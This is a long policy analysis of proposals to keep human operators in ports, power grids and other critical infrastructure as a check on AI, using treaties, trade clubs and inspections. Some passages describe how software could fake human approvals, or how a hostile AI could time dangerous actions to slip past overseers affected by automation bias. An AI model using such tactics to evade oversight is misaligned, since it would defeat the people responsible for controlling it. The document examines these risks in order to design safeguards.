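A similar procedure could suit ports and power stations, which are few and can't move abroad. A dismissed crane operator, or anyone else who knew that the cranes were running without staff, could complain. The penalty would need adapting, since a port doesn't export goods of its own. Importers might pay more duty on containers that had passed through the port.

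### Diamonds that governments certify themselves

The Kimberley Process began in 2003, after rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone had funded wars with diamonds. Members trade rough diamonds only with one another, in sealed packages with government certificates, so the scheme is a trade club. *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* reports that it had 86 member countries in November 2025, including almost every country important to the trade.

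Kimberley Process certificates give limited proof of a diamond's origin. According to IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, the controls don't cover cut or polished stones, and trading centres can issue "mixed origin" certificates that don't name the source countries. The scheme banned exports from the Central African Republic from 2013 to 2024, but members stopped only a handful of shipments from there and from Côte d'Ivoire, which was also under embargo, and hundreds of thousands of carats of conflict diamonds still reached the market. A coalition of campaign groups, quoted by Jeweller, argues that embargoes without strong supporting measures "fuel smuggling and violence".

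Members of the Kimberley Process decide by consensus, which protects the largest producers. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, so it accepts stones that pay for a government's war. In November 2025 members failed for the third year running to widen that definition. In *Kimberley Process*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) complains that they also couldn't discuss Russia, which mines around a third of the world's diamonds. A club for human-operated grids that let each government certify its own grid, and gave each one a veto, would probably end up with a similarly narrow certificate.

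### What auditors miss

Private auditors are an alternative to governments that certify themselves, but they have a poor record in the clothing industry, where brands have hired them for decades to check working conditions in foreign factories. In 2020 Judd and Kuruvilla examined 40,458 factory audits and found about 45% of them unreliable (*Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, The Conversation). In China and India more than half relied on false or doubtful information. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so the errors mostly favoured the factories.

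Human Rights Watch reports that factories coach workers and keep a second set of books to deceive auditors, which is easier when they have notice of a visit. It also cites research in which the factory had to pay the auditors in nearly half the cases. AsiaGlobal Online explains that auditors have little power to investigate suspected lies and rarely face legal consequences for a wrong report. *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025), a report by the campaign group Partners for Dignity & Rights based on three case studies, accuses auditing firms of helping companies avoid responsibility.

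Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an experiment on pollution audits in India, run by Esther Duflo and her colleagues. Some plants chose and paid their own auditors as usual, while others received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a common fund. The researchers found that auditors chosen by plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors, whose work the researchers also spot-checked, were more truthful, and their plants then polluted less.

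A port can easily stage its staffing for an audit, even though counting operators sounds easier than finding unpaid overtime. Suppose a port saves $2 million a year by dismissing its crane operators. Before an announced audit, it could hire 20 of them back for the day at $500 each, or $10,000 in total. They would pass even a practical test with the software switched off. Inspectors would have to arrive unannounced and compare the people on duty with the payroll.

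### A container of machine parts

Suppose a container of machine parts travels from an inland factory to a buyer overseas. By the time it arrives, it has depended on five systems.

| Stage | What a certificate could confirm | What it could build on |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Qualified people can run the network | A national inspection |
| Factory | Qualified people can run the machines | The exporter's customs papers |
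| Railway | Trains have drivers, and signals have controllers | The rail company's safety licence |
| Port | People can operate the cranes | The port named in the shipping documents |
| Ship | A master and crew are on board | The ship's safe manning document |

Ships are the easiest to check, because inspectors at the destination can board them and compare the crew with the manning document. A port needs one certificate for everything that passes through it, and customs can match that certificate to the container. Railways are harder to link to a specific shipment, since customs papers needn't identify the train, but a country has few rail companies and could certify each of them.

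Including factories in the rule would be expensive, and they may not belong there, since a bolt factory, for example, isn't critical infrastructure. Leaving them out would remove most of the inspections, but an AI that controlled many automated factories would still need fewer people.

Product labels make the least sense for the electricity grid. Suppose a country has 20,000 exporting factories and 40 grid control rooms. If every factory had to document the staffing of its electricity supply at a cost of $2,000 a year, the total would be $40 million a year, all for information about the same 40 rooms. Inspecting each room directly for $50,000 would cost $2 million. Even if a factory signed a contract with a well-staffed power station, the same control rooms would still balance the whole network, and the factory couldn't hire people to work in them. The government can require the grid company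 to do so, so it makes more sense to rate the country than its products.

A country rating also avoids some tracing. The steel in the bolts may have come from a mill on another country's grid, and a label would have to cover that mill too. If the bolt-making country belongs to the club, it has already charged the mill's country at its own border.

### Rating a whole country

The revised shrimp ban is the best legal model for such a rating. An importing country would require a result, such as running the grid for an hour without the software, and let governments choose how many operators they need to achieve it. It would have to offer them all the same help and time. It would probably also have to exempt a producer that isn't connected to the grid, such as a smelter with its own staffed power station, because the appeals body objected to turning away shrimp caught with the right equipment.

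The United States began using a form of country rating against forced labour in July 2026, when it put tariffs on 60 economies for failing to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban (USTR 2026). The rate is 12.5% for most of them. It is 10% for seventeen, including Canada, India and Mexico, because they have a full or partial ban or a trade agreement that commits them to one. Five others, including the European Union and Japan, have separate terms. The 60 economies supply over 90% of American imports, according to Covington's *USTR Announces Findings and Calls for Comments in Section 301 Forced Labor* (2026).

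These tariffs give countries a weak reason to improve. For a country that sells the United States $10 billion of taxable goods, adopting a ban would cut the duty from $1.25 billion to $1 billion, and nothing the country did would remove the rest. In Nordhaus's climate club, by contrast, a country that joins pays no penalty. The American trade representative says that some partners moved quickly to adopt bans, so even a small difference may have had an effect, at least on their formal rules.

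Many people doubt that forced labour was the reason for the tariffs. Rules of the Chain's *The USTR Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation* calls the findings a pretext, because the investigation began after the Supreme Court struck down an earlier set of tariffs. Small businesses have sued on similar grounds, according to the South China Morning Post's *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new 'forced labour' tariffs* (2026). Brazil, which faces the 12.5% rate on top of another 25%, asked for a WTO panel in November, and the United States blocked its first request.

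A government that rates other countries and collects tariffs on goods from those that fail has a financial interest in failing them, just as an auditor paid by a factory has an interest in passing it. To avoid this conflict of interest, a human-operation club could leave the rating to inspectors paid from a common fund that all members contribute to.

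## Human oversight clauses in international agreements on AI

Inspectors need a standard to apply, and one possible source is the call for human oversight in most international agreements on AI. These agreements usually take oversight to mean that somebody can watch a system and stop it, without requiring a person to operate it.

### Watching, approving and doing the work

Suppose a container terminal has ten automatic cranes, each making 30 moves an hour. A duty of oversight would require a person who can watch the cranes and intervene, and one supervisor with screens and a stop button might be enough. A duty of approval would require a person to approve each move before it happened. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the terminal would need three people to approve 300 moves an hour. A duty to have people do the work would require an operator for every crane, or ten people.

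A clause that requires people to do the work keeps an AI more dependent on them than one that requires them only to supervise or approve it. At a container port where people only supervise, the cranes keep moving if the supervisor leaves. Where people must approve the cranes' movements, the cranes stop if the approvers leave, unless the software can fake an approval. Where people must operate the cranes, the software cannot move containers by faking an approval, provided that the cranes have no automatic mode it can switch on.

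The MASS Code requires a ship's master to be able to take over, which is a demanding form of oversight because the master must be able to do work that he or she doesn't normally do.

### Four civilian texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. Article 8 requires each government to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. It doesn't require a person to watch the system. The treaty's explanatory report counts audits, codes of practice and regulators as forms of oversight, so a government could plausibly comply by auditing its grid software once a year.

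The Council of Europe's AI convention isn't in force. As of October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, according to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Union isn't a member, so three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify. Even if they all ratified before the end of December, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

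Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies, which run many ports and grids. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The European Union will rely on its AI Act.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, organisations that build or use AI should provide safeguards such as a capacity for human oversight, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly.

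UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, with China among the members adopting it. The recommendation is also non-binding, but it comes closer to requiring human approval. It provides that "final human determination should apply" where a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death, which might cover a decision to cut off a city's electricity. It also accepts that people may hand over control in limited contexts because the AI does the job better.

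The EU's AI Act is much more specific. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

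The Act requires human approval only when software identifies a person remotely from a face or other physical feature. Two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border work. The Act has no such rule for critical infrastructure.

Under the EU AI Act, AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component, such as software that monitors water pressure. A program that only schedules maintenance crews probably wouldn't qualify. The stop button described in Article 14 is also less useful on a power grid than on a crane. Stopping the software may cause a blackout if nobody can balance supply and demand by hand, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be able to run the grid without it.

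These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The delay also affects how the Union will apply the Council of Europe's convention to companies, which it plans to do through the Act.

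| Text | Legal force | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | Governments | Oversight, which could be an audit |
| OECD principles | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use AI | People able to oversee and override |
| UNESCO recommendation | Voluntary | Mainly governments | Oversight, and human decisions on life and death |
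| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Companies that build high-risk AI | People able to oversee, override and stop it |

None of the four requires a person to do the work.

The newest agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These measures could make AI safer without keeping human operators in control rooms.

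The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. As an alternative to an agreement among all countries, Schulman suggested that the companies supplying the models require human involvement themselves. The Paris Call shows that some suppliers will sign a joint text with governments. But if those suppliers refused to sell to a port that had dismissed its operators, the port could buy from Google or a Chinese company.

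### What the security exemptions leave out

The Council of Europe's convention doesn't cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the treaty's principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats". SecurityWeek adds that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as a security matter. That would be easy to do for a power grid, since governments already treat attacks on grids as threats to national security.

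The AI Act's exemption is narrower. It covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system controlling a power grid that serves both homes and military bases should stay within the Act. AI used at a naval port or an army's own power station could fall outside both texts.

### Decisions to use nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under this wording, a person must approve the use of nuclear weapons, but software could still detect missiles, recommend targets and transmit the order.

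Neither president gave up much, because a government has its own reasons to keep software from starting a nuclear war, whatever its rival does. The statement also provided no way to check compliance.

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in 2022, when they promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. That promise would cover some of the work done before and after the approval.

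A statement by two leaders doesn't bind their successors. The White House's summary of President Trump's October 2025 deal with Xi dealt with trade and did not repeat the statement. American law offers more continuity, because a later president can't drop a policy set by statute without Congress. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

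### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets on their own for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. More than 70 states later supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

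Many countries supported going further. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A Peruvian ambassador had just proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

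But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. When they met in Geneva in November, Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Countries that wanted them, such as Brazil and Austria, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

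On the Saturday, negotiators announced a compromise under which governments will draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding, and the experts will report in 2028.

Under the procedure used to adopt Article 34bis of the road convention, more than 40 of the 128 members would have had to object to block the proposal. That procedure would have made a treaty easier to reach, but the United States and Russia probably would not have joined it.

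The experts did agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Their September 2026 report describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had required the parts to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the looser wording could cover a network of sensors and software whose parts change from one attack to the next. A treaty on power grids would face the same difficulty. If one company's program forecasts demand, another's chooses which power stations to run and a third's opens the switches, the treaty would have to specify which of these programs a person must operate.

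A lower accident rate from automation would weaken the case for keeping human drivers and pilots, but not the humanitarian case for human control of weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls on governments to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". But the ICRC's principle has not persuaded several of the main military powers, and it concerns who decides on an attack, not who does the work.

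### Do overseers catch errors?

The value of an oversight duty depends on whether people notice when the machine is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students working without an automatic aid responded to 97% of certain events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them.

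Expertise reduces automation bias, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing suggested ratings that they were told came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

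Errors at the terminal might be harder to catch because they would be rarer. If the software makes one dangerous move in 30,000 and each of the three approvers checks 100 moves an hour, each will see a dangerous move about once every 300 hours, or every seven or eight working weeks. A hostile AI could also choose when to make a dangerous move, rather than erring at random.

People do catch some errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made a tool display wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them. This suggests that grid operators need instrument readings that don't pass through the software they oversee.

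Oversight may also become harder to justify as AI improves. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to reduce performance. A company could cite that result to argue for removing its overseers. But the result offers little evidence about sabotage, because the experiments measured how well people and AI did ordinary tasks.

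In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. For infrastructure, this would mean planting false readings in a simulator and counting how many the operators catch.

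People may get better at monitoring automated systems if they do some of the work themselves. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with a flight simulator. Participants were poor at noticing failures in an automated engine monitor, but after doing the monitoring themselves for ten minutes, they noticed significantly more failures once the automation was back on. The experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it doesn't show what would happen over years in a control room. But a treaty could require overseers to run the equipment by hand for part of every shift. This would take far fewer people than having an operator for every crane, and it would give overseers regular practice at taking over.

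## Whether states racing on AI would accept common rules

China has rebuilt many of its ports to run on software and the United States mostly hasn't, so a rule requiring human operators would burden China much more. The burden also varies by industry. Both governments might accept such a rule for grid control rooms, but neither would probably accept one for factories.

### China's ports and factories

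By the end of 2025 China was running 60 automated terminals, 30 of them for containers, according to Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026). Its ports handled 354 million twenty-foot equivalent units that year, more than a third of the world total. The Fujian provincial government (2026) describes a terminal in Xiamen, open since 2016, that works "without a single frontline worker in sight". According to Global Times (2025), a skilled lorry driver in a traditional port moves at most a few hundred tonnes a day, while about ten people in an automated port can run dozens of machines at once.

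China could afford to put people back in its ports. If each of the 30 container terminals had to add 400 operators at $25,000 a year each, the total cost would be $300 million a year, or about 85 cents for each container the country handles.

Factories are a much bigger problem. Chinese companies installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. By the end of 2025, over 30% of the country's larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to CGTN (2026). *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), from China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other government bodies, sets a target of 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents by 2027 and calls for model production lines for humanoid robots. It also promotes AI in operating and maintaining infrastructure. China's population is shrinking, which gives its government a reason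 to automate regardless of what other countries do.

Chinese officials are more cautious about the electricity grid. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), a plan from the NDRC and National Energy Administration, calls for at least five specialised AI models in wide use across the energy industry by 2027. But for dispatch, the work of matching power stations' output to demand, it mostly describes AI as "auxiliary decision-making". A Chinese power specialist explains in Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that a grid that puts reliability first can't make full use of AI for dispatch. China would therefore give up little for now by accepting a rule that requires qualified people in control rooms, though the same plan also encourages research on AI control of dispatch.

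### American ports, robots and control rooms

American law already discourages port automation. Ports can't use one federal grant programme to buy fully automated cargo equipment if it would cause a net loss of jobs at the port. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 limited its $3 billion of grants for clean port equipment to "human-operated" machines and "human-maintained" technology. The dockworkers' contract also limits automation until 2030, and President Trump took the union's side during the negotiations. The United States would give up little by accepting an international rule for ports, and the unions might welcome one because it would slow down foreign competitors.

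The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that America and its allies should be world-class makers of robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. That September, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots threaten national security. The US government is therefore unlikely to sign a treaty limiting how many robots American factories can use.

The United States and Canada already share something close to an international rule requiring human operators for power grids. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets standards that bind grid companies in the United States and most of Canada. One standard requires companies to fill their main real-time operating posts with people who hold the corporation's certificate, and American fines can exceed $1 million a day. It doesn't set a minimum number of people or stop software from making most of the decisions.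 But both countries adopted it for ordinary reliability, without relying on concerns about hostile AI.

### Europe and the smaller states

European Union law has required grid companies to train and certify their real-time operators since 2017. The EU is also promoting AI in energy, transport and manufacturing through a strategy it adopted in October 2025. Some members have automated ports to protect, and a rule requiring an operator for every machine would affect Rotterdam before most American ports.

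Smaller states disagree with one another too. Singapore is building what it expects to be the world's largest fully automated port, so it would lose heavily from a rule limiting port automation. A country that buys its AI abroad and has little hope of leading in automation has less to lose and more reason to want control over what it buys. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that her government's ability to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A small country could put that condition in its contracts without waiting for a treaty, but it would help only if the country could still run its grid without the model.

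### The case against agreement

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" superintelligence, his preferred term for AI. This wording comes from Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). AFP's report in Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". If AFP is right, he was objecting specifically to international rules, which would make US support for a convention less likely. He also said that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, so he might accept some limits that the United States sets for itself.

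The speech came amid deep distrust. Days earlier, the United States had moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. An alleged espionage scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia had also strengthened the members of Congress who want tighter export controls.

Distrust matters most for inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals often fail to agree because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. Grid control rooms are an extreme case, because an inspector checking that people can run the network by hand would have to learn which failures they can't handle. In 2024 American agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into the systems of energy, water and transport companies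 to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. Congress would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into American control rooms after that.

Factories are the hardest to include in a treaty because of their military value. A plant that makes delivery drones with few workers could probably make military ones, and keep making them after its workers had left to fight. A treaty could exempt weapons factories, but then each government would have a reason to describe its most automated plants as military. Ports also matter in a war, because armies move most of their heavy equipment by sea. As the ten-state example showed, even a modest advantage over rivals can break up a treaty that trade penalties would otherwise hold together.

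These arguments are strongest against a treaty that covers everything. They depend on governments treating control-room staffing as a strategic question, which the US and Chinese governments don't seem to do yet.

### The carbon price that ships don't pay

The IMO's plan to charge ships for their carbon emissions is a recent test of whether the United States can stop a rule that most large economies want. Under the plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would pay into a fund, part of which would help developing countries. In April 2025, 63 states supported the plan, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), and formal adoption was due that October.

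In August 2025 four members of the American cabinet declared that the United States would not accept an environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). Four days before the October meeting began, the administration said that countries supporting the plan might face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions for ships' crews (The Maritime Executive, *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote*, 2025). gCaptain adds that the United States was considering sanctions on individual officials and a ban on those countries' ships in American ports.

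On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year, and 57 countries supported the motion, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* reports that 49 voted to continue. So at least 14 of the countries that had supported the plan in April did not vote to continue. The motion would have failed if five countries had switched sides, but adopting the plan required two-thirds of the votes, and 49 out of 106 is only 46%.

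The threats continued in a State Department cable, which said that the United States "will not tolerate" a fund that spends the revenue on cutting the industry's emissions, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reports that the plan still survived the next talks largely intact. A later working group ended without an agreed text, and several delegations argued that the treaty the plan would amend didn't allow compulsory payments. On 30 November 2026 the IMO gave up the day it had reserved for a vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

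Most governments still backed the plan, including China, Brazil and the members of the European Union, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). But the talks produced a weaker outline for further negotiations in April 2027. It leaves the emissions targets open and would let shipping companies invest in green projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The United States prefers a voluntary reward scheme, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Ships would now have to comply in 2030 at the earliest. Gao reports that the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, saying that forcing one through could make the rules harder to implement.

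A trade club penalises countries that stay out of an agreement, but the American campaign threatened countries for joining one. Support from China and Europe together was not enough to protect the carbon price. A government considering a human-operation rule would have to expect the same treatment if the United States opposed it.

The United States objected to the carbon price largely because it resembled a global tax, and other oil producers backed its objection. But a rule on who may operate a crane needn't raise any money, and some American unions support it. The precedent applies more directly if American AI and robot companies persuade the government that such a rule would shrink their market.

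Governments could also avoid a vote at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The European Union has charged ships for their emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024, without needing the IMO's permission. Bypassing the IMO wouldn't stop the United States from retaliating, but it would prevent opponents from blocking the rule there.

### The case for agreement

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for years. These inspectors checked what left the plant and didn't need to see most of what happened inside. Inspectors could similarly count the people arriving for each shift at a power company without entering the control room, though the count wouldn't show whether any of them could run the grid.

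The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because the United States and China both belong to it and allow international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. Plant managers can withhold trade secrets unrelated to the inspection. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site it suspects, but by 2025 none had done so. Rivals seem willing to accept routine inspections but much more reluctant to make accusations.

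Other precedents are less encouraging. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The United States and China have never agreed to limit each other's nuclear weapons. Staffing rules also look more like the biological convention than the missile treaty, because violations in a control room, like those in a laboratory, can be invisible from outside.

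Fear of losing control of AI might still lead governments to cooperate. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and impossible to verify, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

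On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of these proposals concerns who operates a port or a grid. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the deadline.

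To accept common rules, leaders would have to believe both that AI might escape human control and that keeping people in control rooms would help. Xi Jinping may believe that AI could escape control but doubt that human operators would help, since his government's industrial plan aims to increase machines' "autonomous decision-making". A government that mainly fears hackers could conclude that it needs better security software and fewer staff, because staff can be tricked into giving away passwords.

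### What published proposals would limit

Most published proposals for AI treaties try to stop dangerous systems from being built, rather than limit what they operate.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Training of large models, ownership of chips, some research | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| *Chips for Peace* (2024) | Unregulated development of advanced AI | The United States and its allies, by withholding chips |
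| Certification of states (2023) | Civilian AI below an agreed standard | Importing countries, by refusing goods |
| *AI 2040* (2026) | Growth in robots and computing, and where AI-run industry may operate | The United States, China and other participants |

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose banning any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ calculations. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At a realistic speed, 16 of these chips perform about $6.4 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second, so reaching the limit would take them

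$$\frac{10^{24}}{6.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about five years. A small unregistered group of chips therefore couldn't break the ban quickly. Chips suit this kind of rule because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and inspectors can count them. If the ban worked, a rule on staffing would matter less. Staffing would be a second defence in case someone trained a dangerous system anyway.

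The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposes a club whose members would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and keep the necessary chips from countries that don't join. The proposal relies on the United States and its allies controlling the supply of chips. A club formed to keep humans operating critical infrastructure could withhold chips from non-members only if the United States belonged to it.

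*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, comes closest to proposing the trade measures that a human-operation rule would need. It proposes an international body that would certify whole countries, not individual companies. Members could then refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them. The proposal is meant for AI safety standards, but governments could add a test of whether people can run the grid without the software.

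*AI 2040* would limit automation itself through its cap on robots and its monitored zones. A country could stay under the cap and still have nobody in its grid control rooms, because the software that runs a grid doesn't need robots. None of the four proposals would set a minimum number of human operators for ports, power stations or grids.

### A club without Washington or Beijing

No government appears to have proposed an automation club, but some leaders have suggested using market access to spread AI rules. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of market access, allAfrica reports. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the Call by late November, up from six countries at its launch.

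Suppose the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia formed a club that required qualified people in control rooms and ports. The table gives rough shares of world goods imports in 2024, excluding trade within the European Union.

| Importers | Share of world imports |
|---|---|
| European Union | 13% |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 15% |
| The whole club | 28% |
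| United States | 16% |
| China | 13% |

China sold these countries about $1 trillion of goods that year. A 1% tariff would raise $10 billion, and if Chinese exporters absorbed a fifth of it, they would lose $2 billion a year. That is nearly seven times the $300 million it would cost to put operators back in China's automated container terminals in the earlier example. So the club's market is probably large enough to influence China's decision about ports.

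The club's tariff is too low to make China accept limits on factory automation. China's manufacturers add more than $4.5 trillion of value a year, and giving up automation worth just 0.1% of that would cost them over twice as much as the tariff. The club would do better to leave factories out of its rules, since covering them would require tariffs high enough to start a trade war.

The members might not agree either. South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country, and Japan is short of workers. Both might accept a rule that lets one qualified person supervise several cranes but reject a rule that requires an operator for each. Both countries also export a lot to the United States, which could threaten them as it threatened supporters of the carbon price.

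Adding the United States would raise the club's share to 44% of world imports and remove that threat. American ports and control rooms could meet a moderate standard with few changes. But China would then be the main country paying the tariff and have good reason to see the club as another American attempt to hold it back.

Grids would therefore be the easiest place to start. North America and the European Union both require trained or certified operators already, and could agree to recognise each other's standards and add a yearly test of running the network without AI. China could join later fairly easily while its grid companies still use AI mainly for advice. Joining would become harder once those companies had handed dispatch over to AI and dismissed their operators.
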